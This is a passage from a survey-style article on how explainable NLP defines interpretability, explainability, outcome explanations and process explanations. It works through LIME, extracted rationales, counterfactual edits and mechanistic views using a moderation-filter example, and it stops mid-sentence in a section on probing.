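# Definitions of interpretability in explainable natural language processing and the purposes they serve

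## What explainable NLP explains, and why interpretability has no agreed definition

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translating, searching and sorting text and answering questions. Explainable NLP is the research field that tries to make NLP systems and their outputs understandable to people. Research in this field most often involves text classifiers and language models. A text classifier, such as a spam filter, assigns a piece of text to a category, usually with a probability. A language model learns from large amounts of text which words are likely to go where, and can then produce new text.

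Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* that the field long relied on techniques people can read directly, such as rules, decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature of the text. Deep neural networks then replaced many of these techniques because the networks perform better. A neural network spreads its calculation over millions or billions of numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning by themselves. Researchers call such a system a black box, which Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) define in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* as a system whose internal logic is hidden from the user. The logic may be hidden because a company keeps it secret, or because people can't understand it even when they are free to inspect it.

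Suppose a website uses a neural network as a moderation filter. Someone posts the comment "You people ruin everything". The filter gives it a 0.90 probability of being abusive and removes it, and five people ask for an explanation. The person who wrote the comment wants to know what in those four words counted against it. The engineer who maintains the filter wants to know how the network gets from the words to 0.90. An auditor, who already has an explanation, wants to know whether the stated reason produced the score. The website's complaints officer wants an explanation that the writer will find convincing. A human moderator who works alongside the filter wants to predict what it will do with the next comment, such as "You people are the best".

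One answer will rarely satisfy all five. Highlighting "You people" might satisfy the writer and the complaints officer, but the engineer might learn almost nothing from it. The highlighting could also be wrong without the writer or the complaints officer noticing.

### Scope and origin

Researchers commonly sort explanations by how much they cover. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as the removal of one comment. A global explanation covers the model's whole behaviour; Guidotti and colleagues write that a person with global understanding can "follow the entire reasoning leading to all the different possible outcomes". An engineer might want something in between, such as an account of all the harmless comments that the filter wrongly removed.

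The other common distinction concerns where the explanation comes from. A self-explaining model produces its explanation as part of predicting. A post-hoc explanation takes an extra step after the prediction. Danilevsky and colleagues crossed the two distinctions and sorted 50 papers from seven years of the main NLP conferences into the resulting categories. Applied to the moderation filter, the categories look like this, with the number of papers in brackets:

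| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The filter outputs a weight for each word as it scores the comment (35) | A separate program deletes words from the comment and records how the 0.90 changes (11) |
| Global | The filter is itself a short list of rules that anyone can read (1) | An engineer fits a small decision tree to thousands of the filter's decisions (3) |

The count is lopsided partly because Danilevsky and colleagues focused their survey on work that justifies predictions to an end user. Still, it suggests that, in practice, much of the field at that time took "explainable" to mean something shown next to one output.

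More recently, researchers have tried to build interpretability in from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Steerling-8B with interpretability as a constraint alongside the usual training objective. The model can attribute any group of words it generates to parts of the input, to concepts that people understand, and to training data. They found that interpretability improved as they scaled up the models, which counts against the common belief that it must reduce performance. But these attributions are one kind of explanation, and the moderator who wants to predict the next decision may need another.

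### General definitions and their gaps

Perhaps the most borrowed definition comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which describes interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", adapted from a dictionary entry for "interpret". This definition usefully makes interpretability depend on a person as well as on a model. Its weakness is that it relies on the word "explain", and Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". It also doesn't specify which human or which terms. A table of network weights may be understandable to an engineer but useless to someone whose comment the model removed.

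Doshi-Velez and Kim criticized two habits that loose definitions of interpretability allowed. Researchers would declare a type of model interpretable, such as a short list of rules, and then look for the best model of that type. Or they would show that a system was useful in some application and infer that it must be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that both habits rely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and that neither helps anyone compare a model that uses few features with a model that reasons from a few typical examples. They proposed developing working definitions from evidence, especially from experiments in which people use explanations to perform a task.

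*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. It separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information users can get from the model. Transparency has three levels. A person might be able to work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time, understand each input and parameter individually, or understand the training algorithm well enough to prove that it will settle on one solution. A moderation filter that adds up weights for twenty words is transparent at all three levels. With a hundred thousand words, nobody could work through the calculation in a reasonable time, though each weight would still be readable. Lipton concludes that linear models and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a very large one may be less transparent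 than a compact neural network.

Under this scheme, people offer post-hoc explanations but no transparency, because they regularly explain their decisions but nobody can trace what their brains did. Such explanations are often useful and sometimes false. Lipton gives the example of university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has disguised racial or gender discrimination. He worries that developers could, even unintentionally, optimise a system to produce similarly misleading reasons. He advised that any claim about interpretability should be based on a specific definition.

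Lipton's split does not fully match the one between self-explaining and post-hoc methods, because a model can explain itself without being transparent. Some models write out a reason while making a prediction. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, classify such explanations as built in, but note that the model may generate the text in an entirely opaque manner.

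Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to study how people explain things. Miller adopts an earlier definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and treats explainability as the same thing. For Miller, explanation is one way to reach that understanding, and it is partly social, because one person transfers knowledge to another and takes account of what the listener already believes. People also ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect to hear one or two causes rather than all of them. The writer of the removed comment may be asking why it was removed when "Politicians ruin everything" stayed up. If "You people" made the difference, pointing to that phrase answers the question, whereas listing every influence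 on the 0.90 would not. Miller calls such a list causal attribution, which a lay reader usually cannot turn into an explanation without help. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) takes the social view further by treating explaining as a two-way exchange that continues until it sufficiently meets the need for explanation.

The problem with this view is that an untrue explanation can satisfy a listener. Miller separates explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how the system made it. But he also allows that when the aim is to generate trust, a convincing but less likely explanation might sometimes serve better than the true cause. The complaints officer could accept such an explanation, but the auditor could not.

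Another approach distinguishes interpretability from explainability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, the level at which it makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one, covering whatever the model does to clarify its workings. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) brought the distinction into NLP and broadened explainability to include explanations from external programs. On its account, a decision tree is interpretable because people can understand it as it stands, and a neural network is explainable if it or an external program can supply explanations. Lipton's point about size still applies to this definition of interpretability, and the definition of explainability doesn't require the explanation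 to be correct.

The definitions of 2026 have not closed these gaps. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines interpretability as how far an observer can make meaningful sense of something, whether that is a model, an event or somebody's account of either, and explainability as the ability to put together and pass on an account meant to make something understandable. The useful addition is that interpretation happens twice. The engineer interprets the filter and writes an explanation, and then the person who wrote the comment has to interpret the explanation, perhaps differently. Zhong states plainly that these are not measurement scales, since what counts as meaningful depends on the person's task and background. In the same year Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), wrote the gap into a formula. Training, they suggest, should minimise a model's prediction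 error

$$\arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(f(z;\theta), y) \quad \text{such that } f \text{ is "interpretable" for } h$$

where *f* is the model, *θ* its adjustable numbers, *z* the input, *y* the correct answer, *L* the error and *h* the person or other entity that has to understand. Everything in the expression has a precise meaning except the word in quotation marks. They fill it in for an idealised user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and accept that different assumptions about the user would yield a different theory.

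### Two words and fifteen interviews

The choice between "interpretability" and "explainability" does not reliably show which idea an author has in mind. According to Luo and colleagues, machine-learning researchers tend to use "interpretability" and researchers in human-computer interaction "explainability", often for the same thing. Authors who do distinguish the terms do so in incompatible ways. In *DeformAr* (2025), a thesis on recognising names in Arabic text, explainability concerns what a model predicted and why, and interpretability concerns how it reached the prediction internally. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) reverses this, using interpretability for "why?" and explainability for "how?". The US standards agency NIST (2021), in a draft taxonomy of AI risk, likewise linked explainability to the model's operations. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability"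 in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) gives another definition, in which explainability means relating one's understanding of a model to existing scientific knowledge.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists who work with these methods, ten from industry and five from universities, about their goals, methods and vocabulary. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024. Seven of the 15 said that "explainability" and "interpretability" are interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's output, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one of them put it. Ten tied interpretability to the model and its internals, whatever the particular output. At least two people must therefore have called the words interchangeable and also given interpretability a technical meaning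 of its own.

Even the shared association with internals was loose. One interviewee's example was understanding "how model's weights are updated", which concerns how the model learns and would not help the engineer see how the finished filter scored a comment. Practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than academics. The interviewers found their 15 participants through contacts, referrals and searches, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field at large. But the interviews show that experienced specialists can disagree about the basic terms, and most interviewees wanted common definitions.

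### From one word to several standards

One response is to divide interpretability into several dimensions. Luo and colleagues condense the literature into four. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the model's decision process. Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations, unless the inputs differ in a way that matters to the task. Comprehensibility is whether the end user can understand the explanation, which depends on the user's background. Trustworthiness, in their usage, is how much users trust the method.

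That last label can mislead, because "trustworthy" ordinarily means deserving of trust, while Luo and colleagues measure whether users trust a method. They warn that a method users trust but that is neither accurate nor faithful could be the worst case, since it offers convincing explanations for wrong or biased predictions. A high score on one dimension is therefore no evidence of a high score on another.

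Five narrower definitions cover most of what people in explainable NLP want. An outcome explanation gives the reasons for one particular prediction without setting out the model's whole logic, which is what the writer of the comment wanted. Guidotti and colleagues formally defined it in 2018. A process explanation, which is what the engineer wanted, describes how the model gets from input to output, either for one comment or in general. This term is looser and has several senses. The boundary between the two is not always sharp. Danilevsky and colleagues adopt the outcome definition but describe its aim as understanding "how a model arrives at its result", which sounds like a process explanation.

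The auditor cares about faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. The complaints officer cares about plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. The moderator wants simulatability, or how well a person can predict the model's output when given an explanation.

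## Outcome explanation as reasons for a single prediction

The person whose comment the moderation filter removed wants the reasons for one decision. Guidotti and colleagues gave this request a formal definition, which they call the black box outcome explanation problem. It starts with a black box *b* that takes an input and returns a label, such as a filter that takes a comment and returns "remove" or "keep", and with a dataset *D* of inputs and labels. A procedure *f* uses both to build a simpler predictor that imitates the black box:

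$$c_l = f(b, D)$$

The *l* stands for "local", because people only need to understand this imitator one decision at a time. Another function then takes the black box, the imitator and a single input *x*, and returns an explanation that a person can understand:

$$e = \varepsilon_l(b, c_l, x)$$

The explanation might be one branch of a decision tree, a rule such as "remove any comment that contains 'ruin'", or a short list of words with weights.

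People who build the imitator rarely have the data used to train the black box. Instead, they usually send inputs to the black box, record its outputs and train the imitator on those pairs, which Guidotti and colleagues call reverse engineering. A method that needs only inputs and outputs is model-agnostic, meaning it can work on any black box.

The notation is incomplete because *f* does not take *x* as an input. Read literally, it describes a single imitator for all comments. Some of the best-known methods instead build a new imitator for each comment, which fits the formula only if *D* consists of variants of that comment.

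### Fidelity and the three neighbouring problems

Guidotti and colleagues defined three other problems alongside outcome explanation:

| Problem | Starting point | Result | Example for the moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome explanation | A black box | Reasons for one output | "Ruin" counted most against this comment |
| Model explanation | A black box | A readable imitator of the whole model | A decision tree that makes nearly the same decisions on all comments |
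| Inspection | A black box | A picture or text showing how the model behaves | A chart of how the score rises with the number of insults |
| Transparent design | Training data only | A new model that people can understand without an imitator | A replacement filter made of short rules |

A transparent design can also include a neural network. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a propaganda detector that classifies a sentence by its distance from 20 learned prototypes, each representing a cluster of training sentences. The user sees the training sentences closest to the prototypes that mattered most. The detector scored 0.75 on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, which matched the score of an ordinary network of the same type. Users can inspect the last step of the decision, but a neural network still determines which prototypes a sentence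 is close to.

Outcome explanation and model explanation both depend on fidelity, the share of inputs on which an imitator gives the same output as the black box. Accuracy compares outputs with the correct answers instead. If the filter misjudges 10 of 100 comments and the imitator copies all 100 decisions, the imitator has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. It should copy the mistakes, because someone whose comment the filter wrongly removed needs the reasons for that mistake.

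The definition requires the surrogate to mimic the black box, but it doesn't set a minimum fidelity or specify which inputs to compare them on. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), an update of the 2018 survey, describes comparing them on the same inputs that trained the surrogate. High fidelity on those inputs might not carry over to other comments.

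### How NLP took over the definition

Danilevsky and colleagues, who adopted the definition for their survey, wrote that such explanations can help users build trust in a system's predictions. Of the 50 papers they surveyed, 46 explained individual predictions, but few followed the formula. Twenty-nine explained predictions through the importance of features such as words, while only eight used a surrogate model. Danilevsky and colleagues point out that separating the explainer from the black box makes most sense for surrogates. In most recent NLP work, the same network made the prediction and explained it. The papers also offered little evidence that explanations build trust, since 32 of the 50 either lacked a standard evaluation or examined their explanations only informally, and just nine asked people to evaluate them.

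Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) broadened the definition of outcome explanation further by including methods that give reasons in words, which they surveyed in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*. By their definition, rationalization "justifies a model's output by providing a natural language explanation". An extractive rationale copies fragments of the input, while an abstractive rationale is new text. In one of their examples, the question is where someone getting ready for a long hike put the food. The answer is "backpack", and the abstractive rationale is that people use a backpack to carry food and supplies.

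Gurrapu and colleagues argue that numerical methods demand specialised knowledge, whereas anyone can read a sentence. This helps the writer of the removed comment. But the sentence about backpacks would justify the answer equally well if the model had picked it because "backpack" often appears near "hike". Their definition doesn't exclude this case or mention an imitator. They also credit Guidotti and colleagues with Danilevsky and colleagues' phrase about an end user who wants to understand how a model arrives at its result. By 2023 the purpose of outcome explanation was still to give reasons for one output, but the term had lost most of its formal content.

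### Fitting a local imitator

The method closest to the original formula is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to help people decide whether to trust a prediction or a whole model. LIME treats a comment as a set of words that can each be present or absent. It deletes words at random, runs the black box on each shortened version, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. Formally, the explanation of an input *x* is

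$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the black box (Guidotti and colleagues' *b*), and *g* is a candidate imitator from a family *G* of simple models, such as weighted sums. The function π_x measures how close each variant is to *x*, and Ω measures how complicated the imitator is. The term *L* is the imitation error. For weighted sums it is

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

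where *z* is a variant of the comment and *z′* is the same variant written as a list of ones and zeros for the words present and absent. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for imitators that use up to a fixed number of words and to infinity for longer ones, so the user never sees more than, say, ten words. Explaining one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, with 5,000 variants.

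If only "people" and "ruin" vary in the comment "You people ruin everything", the filter gives 0.90 with both words present, 0.80 with only "ruin", 0.40 with only "people" and 0.30 with neither. A weighted sum fits these scores exactly if it starts from 0.30 and adds 0.50 for "ruin" and 0.10 for "people". (The starting value is added here; the formula that Ribeiro and colleagues print has no constant.) The writer learns that "ruin" raised the score most, and that a highlight on "You people" would have pointed mainly to the wrong word.

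Now suppose that the filter reacts only to the combination. It gives 0.90 when both words are present and 0.30 otherwise. If all four variants count equally, the best weighted sum starts from 0.15 and adds 0.30 for each word:

| Words present | Additive filter | Weighted sum | Combination filter | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Only "ruin" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
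| Only "people" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The imitation of the combination filter is off by 0.15 on every line, and no other choice of weights would make it exact. A weighted sum adds the same amount for "ruin" whether or not "people" is present, whereas the combination filter adds 0.60 for "ruin" when "people" is present and nothing when it is absent. Counting variants close to the original more heavily in the fit would shrink the error on the full comment but enlarge it on the others.

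Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest estimating the explanation's error on the variants and showing it to the user. Their main test of LIME used models simple enough to read directly, each of which relied on at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average, for two types of model and two sets of product reviews. LIME can therefore find the right words, but a method could find both "people" and "ruin" and still misdescribe how they combine.

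LIME can nonetheless expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always under "Atheism". The same type of classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of web pages about religion. Ribeiro and colleagues also devised a way to pick a few explanations that together cover a model's most important words. This gives a broader view of the model and brings a local method somewhat closer to model explanation.

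Another weakness of LIME is that deleting words can leave broken text. Deleting "ruin" leaves "You people everything", which hardly anyone would write, so the filter was probably never trained to score it. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIME-LLM* that such text makes the imitator less reliable, especially in detecting toxic language, where meaning depends on how words combine. They had a language model fill each gap with a fluent alternative without changing the other words. Half of the replacements were meant to preserve the label and half to change it.

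On 150 texts from three tasks, this method's weights agreed better than LIME's with the words people had marked as important. On sentences from film reviews it scored 0.681, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random weights would score 0.5. That was 34% above LIME, which puts LIME at about 0.51. Mihaila and colleagues present the gains as better fidelity, but they measured agreement with people. If a classifier relied on a word that people had not marked, such as "Posting", a correct explanation would score badly on this test.

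### Extracting a highlight

Instead of imitating a finished model, a developer can build one that has to pick out its reasons before it predicts. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The selector, which they call the generator, reads the whole text and marks some of the words. The predictor, which they call the encoder, receives only the marked words. In the notation of *CREST* (2023), a later framework that combines highlights with counterfactual text, the selector produces a list *z* of ones and zeros and the predictor computes

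$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{pred}(x \odot z)$$

where ⊙ means that every word marked zero drops out.

Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Training minimises a cost with three parts:

$$\lVert \mathrm{pred}(x \odot z) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1} \rvert$$

The first term is the prediction error, so the marked words must be enough for a good prediction. The λ₁ term penalises each marked word, which keeps the highlight short. The λ₂ term penalises each switch between marked and unmarked words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

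Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews that rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For about 1,000 reviews, people had labelled which sentences concerned which aspect. When the model predicted the appearance rating, it marked 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these were in sentences about appearance. A network that used attention, a mechanism that weights words inside the model, reached 80.6%. For palate, Lei and colleagues' method reached 80.2%. The test shows that the highlighted words were on topic, but not that they were the best reasons within those sentences.

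Training the two networks together is difficult because marking a word is a yes-or-no choice, and the usual training methods need quantities that change smoothly. Lei and colleagues worked around this by sampling possible highlights, which can make training unstable. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, split training into stages. They first use an ordinary classifier to score each word's importance, with LIME or any other scoring method. An extractor then keeps the top-scoring words or the top-scoring continuous phrase. Finally, a new classifier is trained on these extracts and predicts from them alone.

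Jain and colleagues call the result faithful by construction because the final classifier received no other text, but this guarantee is narrow. If the moderation filter worked this way and marked "people ruin", the writer could be certain that "everything" had no direct effect on the final score, but would not know whether the two marked words mattered separately or only together. The highlight also would not explain why the extractor chose those words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the scores behind the choice need not be faithful, and the model that produced them took the entire comment as input.

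Guidotti and colleagues list the beer-review method under outcome explanation, where it is the only one of their seven entries that applies to text alone. By their definitions it could equally count as transparent design, because the developer trains a new model that produces its own local explanations. A website that already has a filter therefore has to replace it to get this kind of highlight.

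### Editing the input until the output changes

A counterfactual edit answers the question by showing a similar input that gets a different output. Bodria and colleagues give the example of "The movie is not that bad", which a classifier labels positive, and "The movie is that bad", which it labels negative. The standard formula, as Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write it, looks for the closest input with a different prediction:

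$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where *d* measures the distance between two texts, for instance by the number of changed words.

This form suits Miller's observation that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, make the alternative explicit. In one of their examples, a model is given a letter and predicts that Ann's family will travel by train. To explain why it didn't predict "on foot", their system changes a sentence about meeting Ann at the train station so that the writer meets her at home on foot. Explaining why it didn't predict "by car" would require a different edit. They argue that highlights and LIME weights leave the alternative unstated.

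Their system trains an editor, a language model that fills gaps in text. During training, the system hides the words that most affect the classifier, and the editor learns to restore them, given the label. To explain a new prediction, the system hides part of the input, gives the editor the alternative label and tests whether the filled-in text changes the classifier's output. It searches for the smallest gap that works, hiding up to 55% of the text in each round.

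The edits changed the prediction for nearly all of 5,000 film reviews, 99% of newsgroup posts and between 91% and 95% of reading-comprehension questions. They were fluent but not always small, altering on average about 17% of the words in a film review (roughly 40 out of 230) and about a third of the words in the reading passages. With that many changes, a reader may struggle to tell which one mattered. The system also needs access to the classifier's internals to choose which words to hide, so it would not work on a filter that the website rents from another company.

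Anyone who can run the classifier can check an edit, but several edits may work equally well. For the combination filter, removing either "people" or "ruin" lowers the score to 0.30. A writer who sees only "You ruin everything" might conclude that "people" is the forbidden word, even though removing "ruin" would have worked just as well.

### What the definition leaves out

An imitator can match a model's outputs while computing them differently. Suppose the website removes every comment that scores 0.50 or more. For the combination filter, the weighted sum gives 0.75 with both words, 0.45 with one and 0.15 with neither. The weighted sum makes the same decision as the filter on all four variants, so its fidelity is 100%, but its weights wrongly imply that each word adds 0.30 by itself.

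Comparing scores instead of decisions would reveal the error in this case, but even identical scores would not show how the filter produced them. The additive filter might add up separate contributions, or it might have memorised four phrases and their scores. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that a surrogate and the original may have "completely different mechanisms". Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as an accurate proxy for the decision-maker, but their formal definition requires only imitation and a result that people can understand.

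Highlights and counterfactual edits avoid this problem because they don't need a second model to imitate the first. They therefore have nothing that corresponds to *c_l*, so they don't fit the formula exactly. Each supports a limited claim about the model itself, either that the predictor received only the highlighted words or that a particular edit changes the output. Researchers can test further claims, for example by erasing the highlighted words from an ordinary classifier's input, but these tests concern faithfulness, which the definition doesn't mention.

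The definition also doesn't specify how much of the process an explanation should cover. Danilevsky and colleagues discuss a system for mathematical word problems that shows the sequence of operations leading to its answer. The user can check the arithmetic but can't see how the system got from the words of the problem to those operations. Whether that is enough depends on the user, and the formula doesn't define "human understandable". Guidotti and colleagues suggest that experts may want larger explanations and people in a hurry smaller ones, but none of the work they reviewed had measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

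### Outcome explanations for large language models

These methods were first developed for classifiers, which return one label or score. A large language model may return several paragraphs, so it is less clear which output to explain. Many of the strongest models are available only through a paid service that hides their internals, and each altered prompt costs money and may produce a completely different answer. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that the older attribution methods are better suited to tabular data, and that using them on language models is an adaptation rather than a new method.

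Several newer methods still use local imitation. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) draws on LIME by altering parts of a prompt and studying how they affect the model's performance. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) keep the closed model's answer fixed and use a smaller open model for the analysis. They delete words or sentences from the prompt and measure how much less probable the smaller model finds the same answer. This greatly reduces the number of paid requests, and the results were more informative than those from removing one item at a time. However, the weights come from the smaller model, which may reach that answer differently, so they explain the closed model only if the two respond to the prompt in similar ways.

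*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) combines an imitator with something like a highlight. Rezaee and colleagues train a surrogate on a language model's prompts and answers to score how well the sentences of a prompt fit those of an answer. They then train another network to mark the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the answer, with a penalty for marking too many. The marks resemble those of the beer-review selector, but they don't guarantee that the answer depended only on the marked sentences, because the language model read the whole prompt. Rezaee and colleagues therefore describe their results as observations that may point to causes but don't establish them.

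Counterfactual edits have changed more, because researchers can now ask a language model to write them for its own predictions, much as users ask it to write out its reasoning. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million given its size and number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. They collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of input values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

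When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models' edits usually reversed the prediction but were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 reversed its own prediction every time, but in 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest house available. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the edits were the smallest possible. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, that share rose to 14.9%, but many edits no longer reversed the prediction. On an income prediction task, the share that did fell from 97% to 36%. A user who relied on one of the failed edits would wrongly believe that a small change was enough to reverse the prediction.

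Kalyvas and colleagues reached a more favourable result for larger models. They tested ten models from two families, with one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12 percentage point increase in how often a model's edit reversed its own prediction. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. The two findings are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits stayed to the original text but could not know the smallest edit that would have worked. Both studies used models released in 2025 or earlier.

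Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but reversed the models' predictions less often.

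## Process explanation as an account of how the model computes

The engineer who maintains the moderation filter can use LIME or a counterfactual edit to find out which words raised a comment's score. Neither method shows how the network used those words to compute the score of 0.90. The engineer needs a process explanation to learn that. The term "process explanation" has no founding definition like the one Guidotti and colleagues wrote for outcome explanation.

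Much of the research on how models compute is now called mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The research is older than the term. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe work from 1991 in which Jeffrey Elman followed the internal state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. They write that the field's scope and standards are still evolving.

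### Three senses of "process"

"Process" can mean the model's logic over all inputs. Danilevsky and colleagues use the word this way when they write that a global explanation reveals "how the model's predictive process works, independently of any particular input". For the filter, such an explanation would cover every comment anyone might post.

The same survey later uses "prediction process" to mean the route from an input to an output. An engineer could trace that route for the input "You people ruin everything" and still not know how the filter handles sarcasm or Spanish.

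"Process" has a third sense in UK guidance on explaining AI decisions, where it refers to what an organisation did. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute published this non-statutory guidance in 2020. In *Explaining Decisions Made With AI*, a workbook that summarises the guidance, Leslie and Briggs (2021) write that process-based explanations show good governance throughout a system's design and use. The website might describe how it chose the filter's training data, how it tested for bias and who reviews complaints.

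Leslie and Briggs contrast process-based explanations with outcome-based ones, which give the reasoning behind a specific decision, including how the model's components turn inputs into outputs. Much of what NLP researchers call process therefore counts as outcome in the UK guidance. Under that guidance, publishing a testing policy could fulfill a website's promise of a "process explanation" without explaining the 0.90 to the engineer.

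NLP papers generally use "process explanation" in one of the two computational senses, often without specifying which. The difference affects how much a result proves, because a correct trace of how the model processes one comment is only weak evidence of how it processes the next.

### How much of the process an explanation covers

An explanation may describe only part of how a model gets from input to output. Danilevsky and colleagues call this part the explanation's predictive process coverage and consider it an often overlooked aspect of quality. Their example is the previously mentioned system for maths word problems, which displays its operations.

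Suppose the system is given the problem "Notebooks come in packs of 4. Maria buys 3 packs and gives away 5 notebooks. How many are left?" It displays 4 × 3 = 12 and 12 − 5 = 7. These operations fully explain how the system got 7 from the numbers 4, 3 and 5, but not how it got the operations from the text. It might have inferred that giving notebooks away leaves Maria with fewer, or it might subtract whenever a problem contains the word "left".

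The difference would show up on another problem, such as "Maria has 5 notebooks left after giving away 7. How many did she have?" The correct answer is 12, but a system that subtracts whenever it reads "left" would answer 2. The user could not have predicted this error from the first list of operations.

Danilevsky and colleagues compare this with a maths exam, where students usually lose marks for leaving out a critical step. They describe another system that covers more of the process by adding text about the reasoning behind its formulas. However, this text could describe every step and still be wrong about how the system chose the operations.

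Explanations that display the steps of a derivation tend to cover much of the process, while those that point to similar examples may cover little or none of it. Danilevsky and colleagues note that a list of operations might be enough for an advanced technical user, so they don't conclude that more coverage is always better. They also don't propose a way to score coverage. A missing step is easy to see in the solution to a word problem, but for a neural network with billions of parameters, someone first has to decide what counts as a step.

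### Mechanisms as relations between two states

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) defines a mechanism as "a process that constitutes a relation between two states of the NLP system". A state is any form the data takes during processing, such as the raw text, the numbers inside the network or the final output. For example, a network's fourth layer is the mechanism between the third layer's output and the fourth's, while the entire model is the mechanism between the raw text and the prediction.

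To explain, by their definition, is to extract insights into a mechanism and communicate them to the people concerned in understandable terms. They distinguish four types of mechanism:

| Type | What it relates | Question about the moderation filter | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | The text and the prediction | Which words raised the score? | LIME |
| Concept-output | An idea in the text and the prediction | How much does a hostile tone raise the score? | Rewriting the comment in a friendly tone |
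| Input-internal | The text and the network's internal numbers | Does the sixth layer register that the comment addresses the reader? | Probing |
| Internal-internal | Two sets of internal numbers | How does the sixth layer affect a neuron in the ninth? | Tracing connections between neurons |

The definition is broad enough to include outcome explanations, since LIME relates the text to the prediction. The engineer, unlike the comment writer, wants an explanation that includes at least one state between the two. Many experiments change something inside the network and measure the effect on its output, which fits the general definition but none of the four types.

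Calderon and Reichart allow partial explanations, citing Miller's point that people select a few causes when they explain something. This is reasonable, because a developer who wants to repair one component doesn't need an account of all the others. But an explanation can then satisfy the definition while covering a tiny part of the computation, so researchers have to report coverage separately.

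### Probing

A neural network processes text in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations. Probing tests whether someone could read a particular piece of information from them. The researcher runs many texts through the network, saves the activations from one layer and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of each text. For a yes-or-no property, the probe can be as simple as

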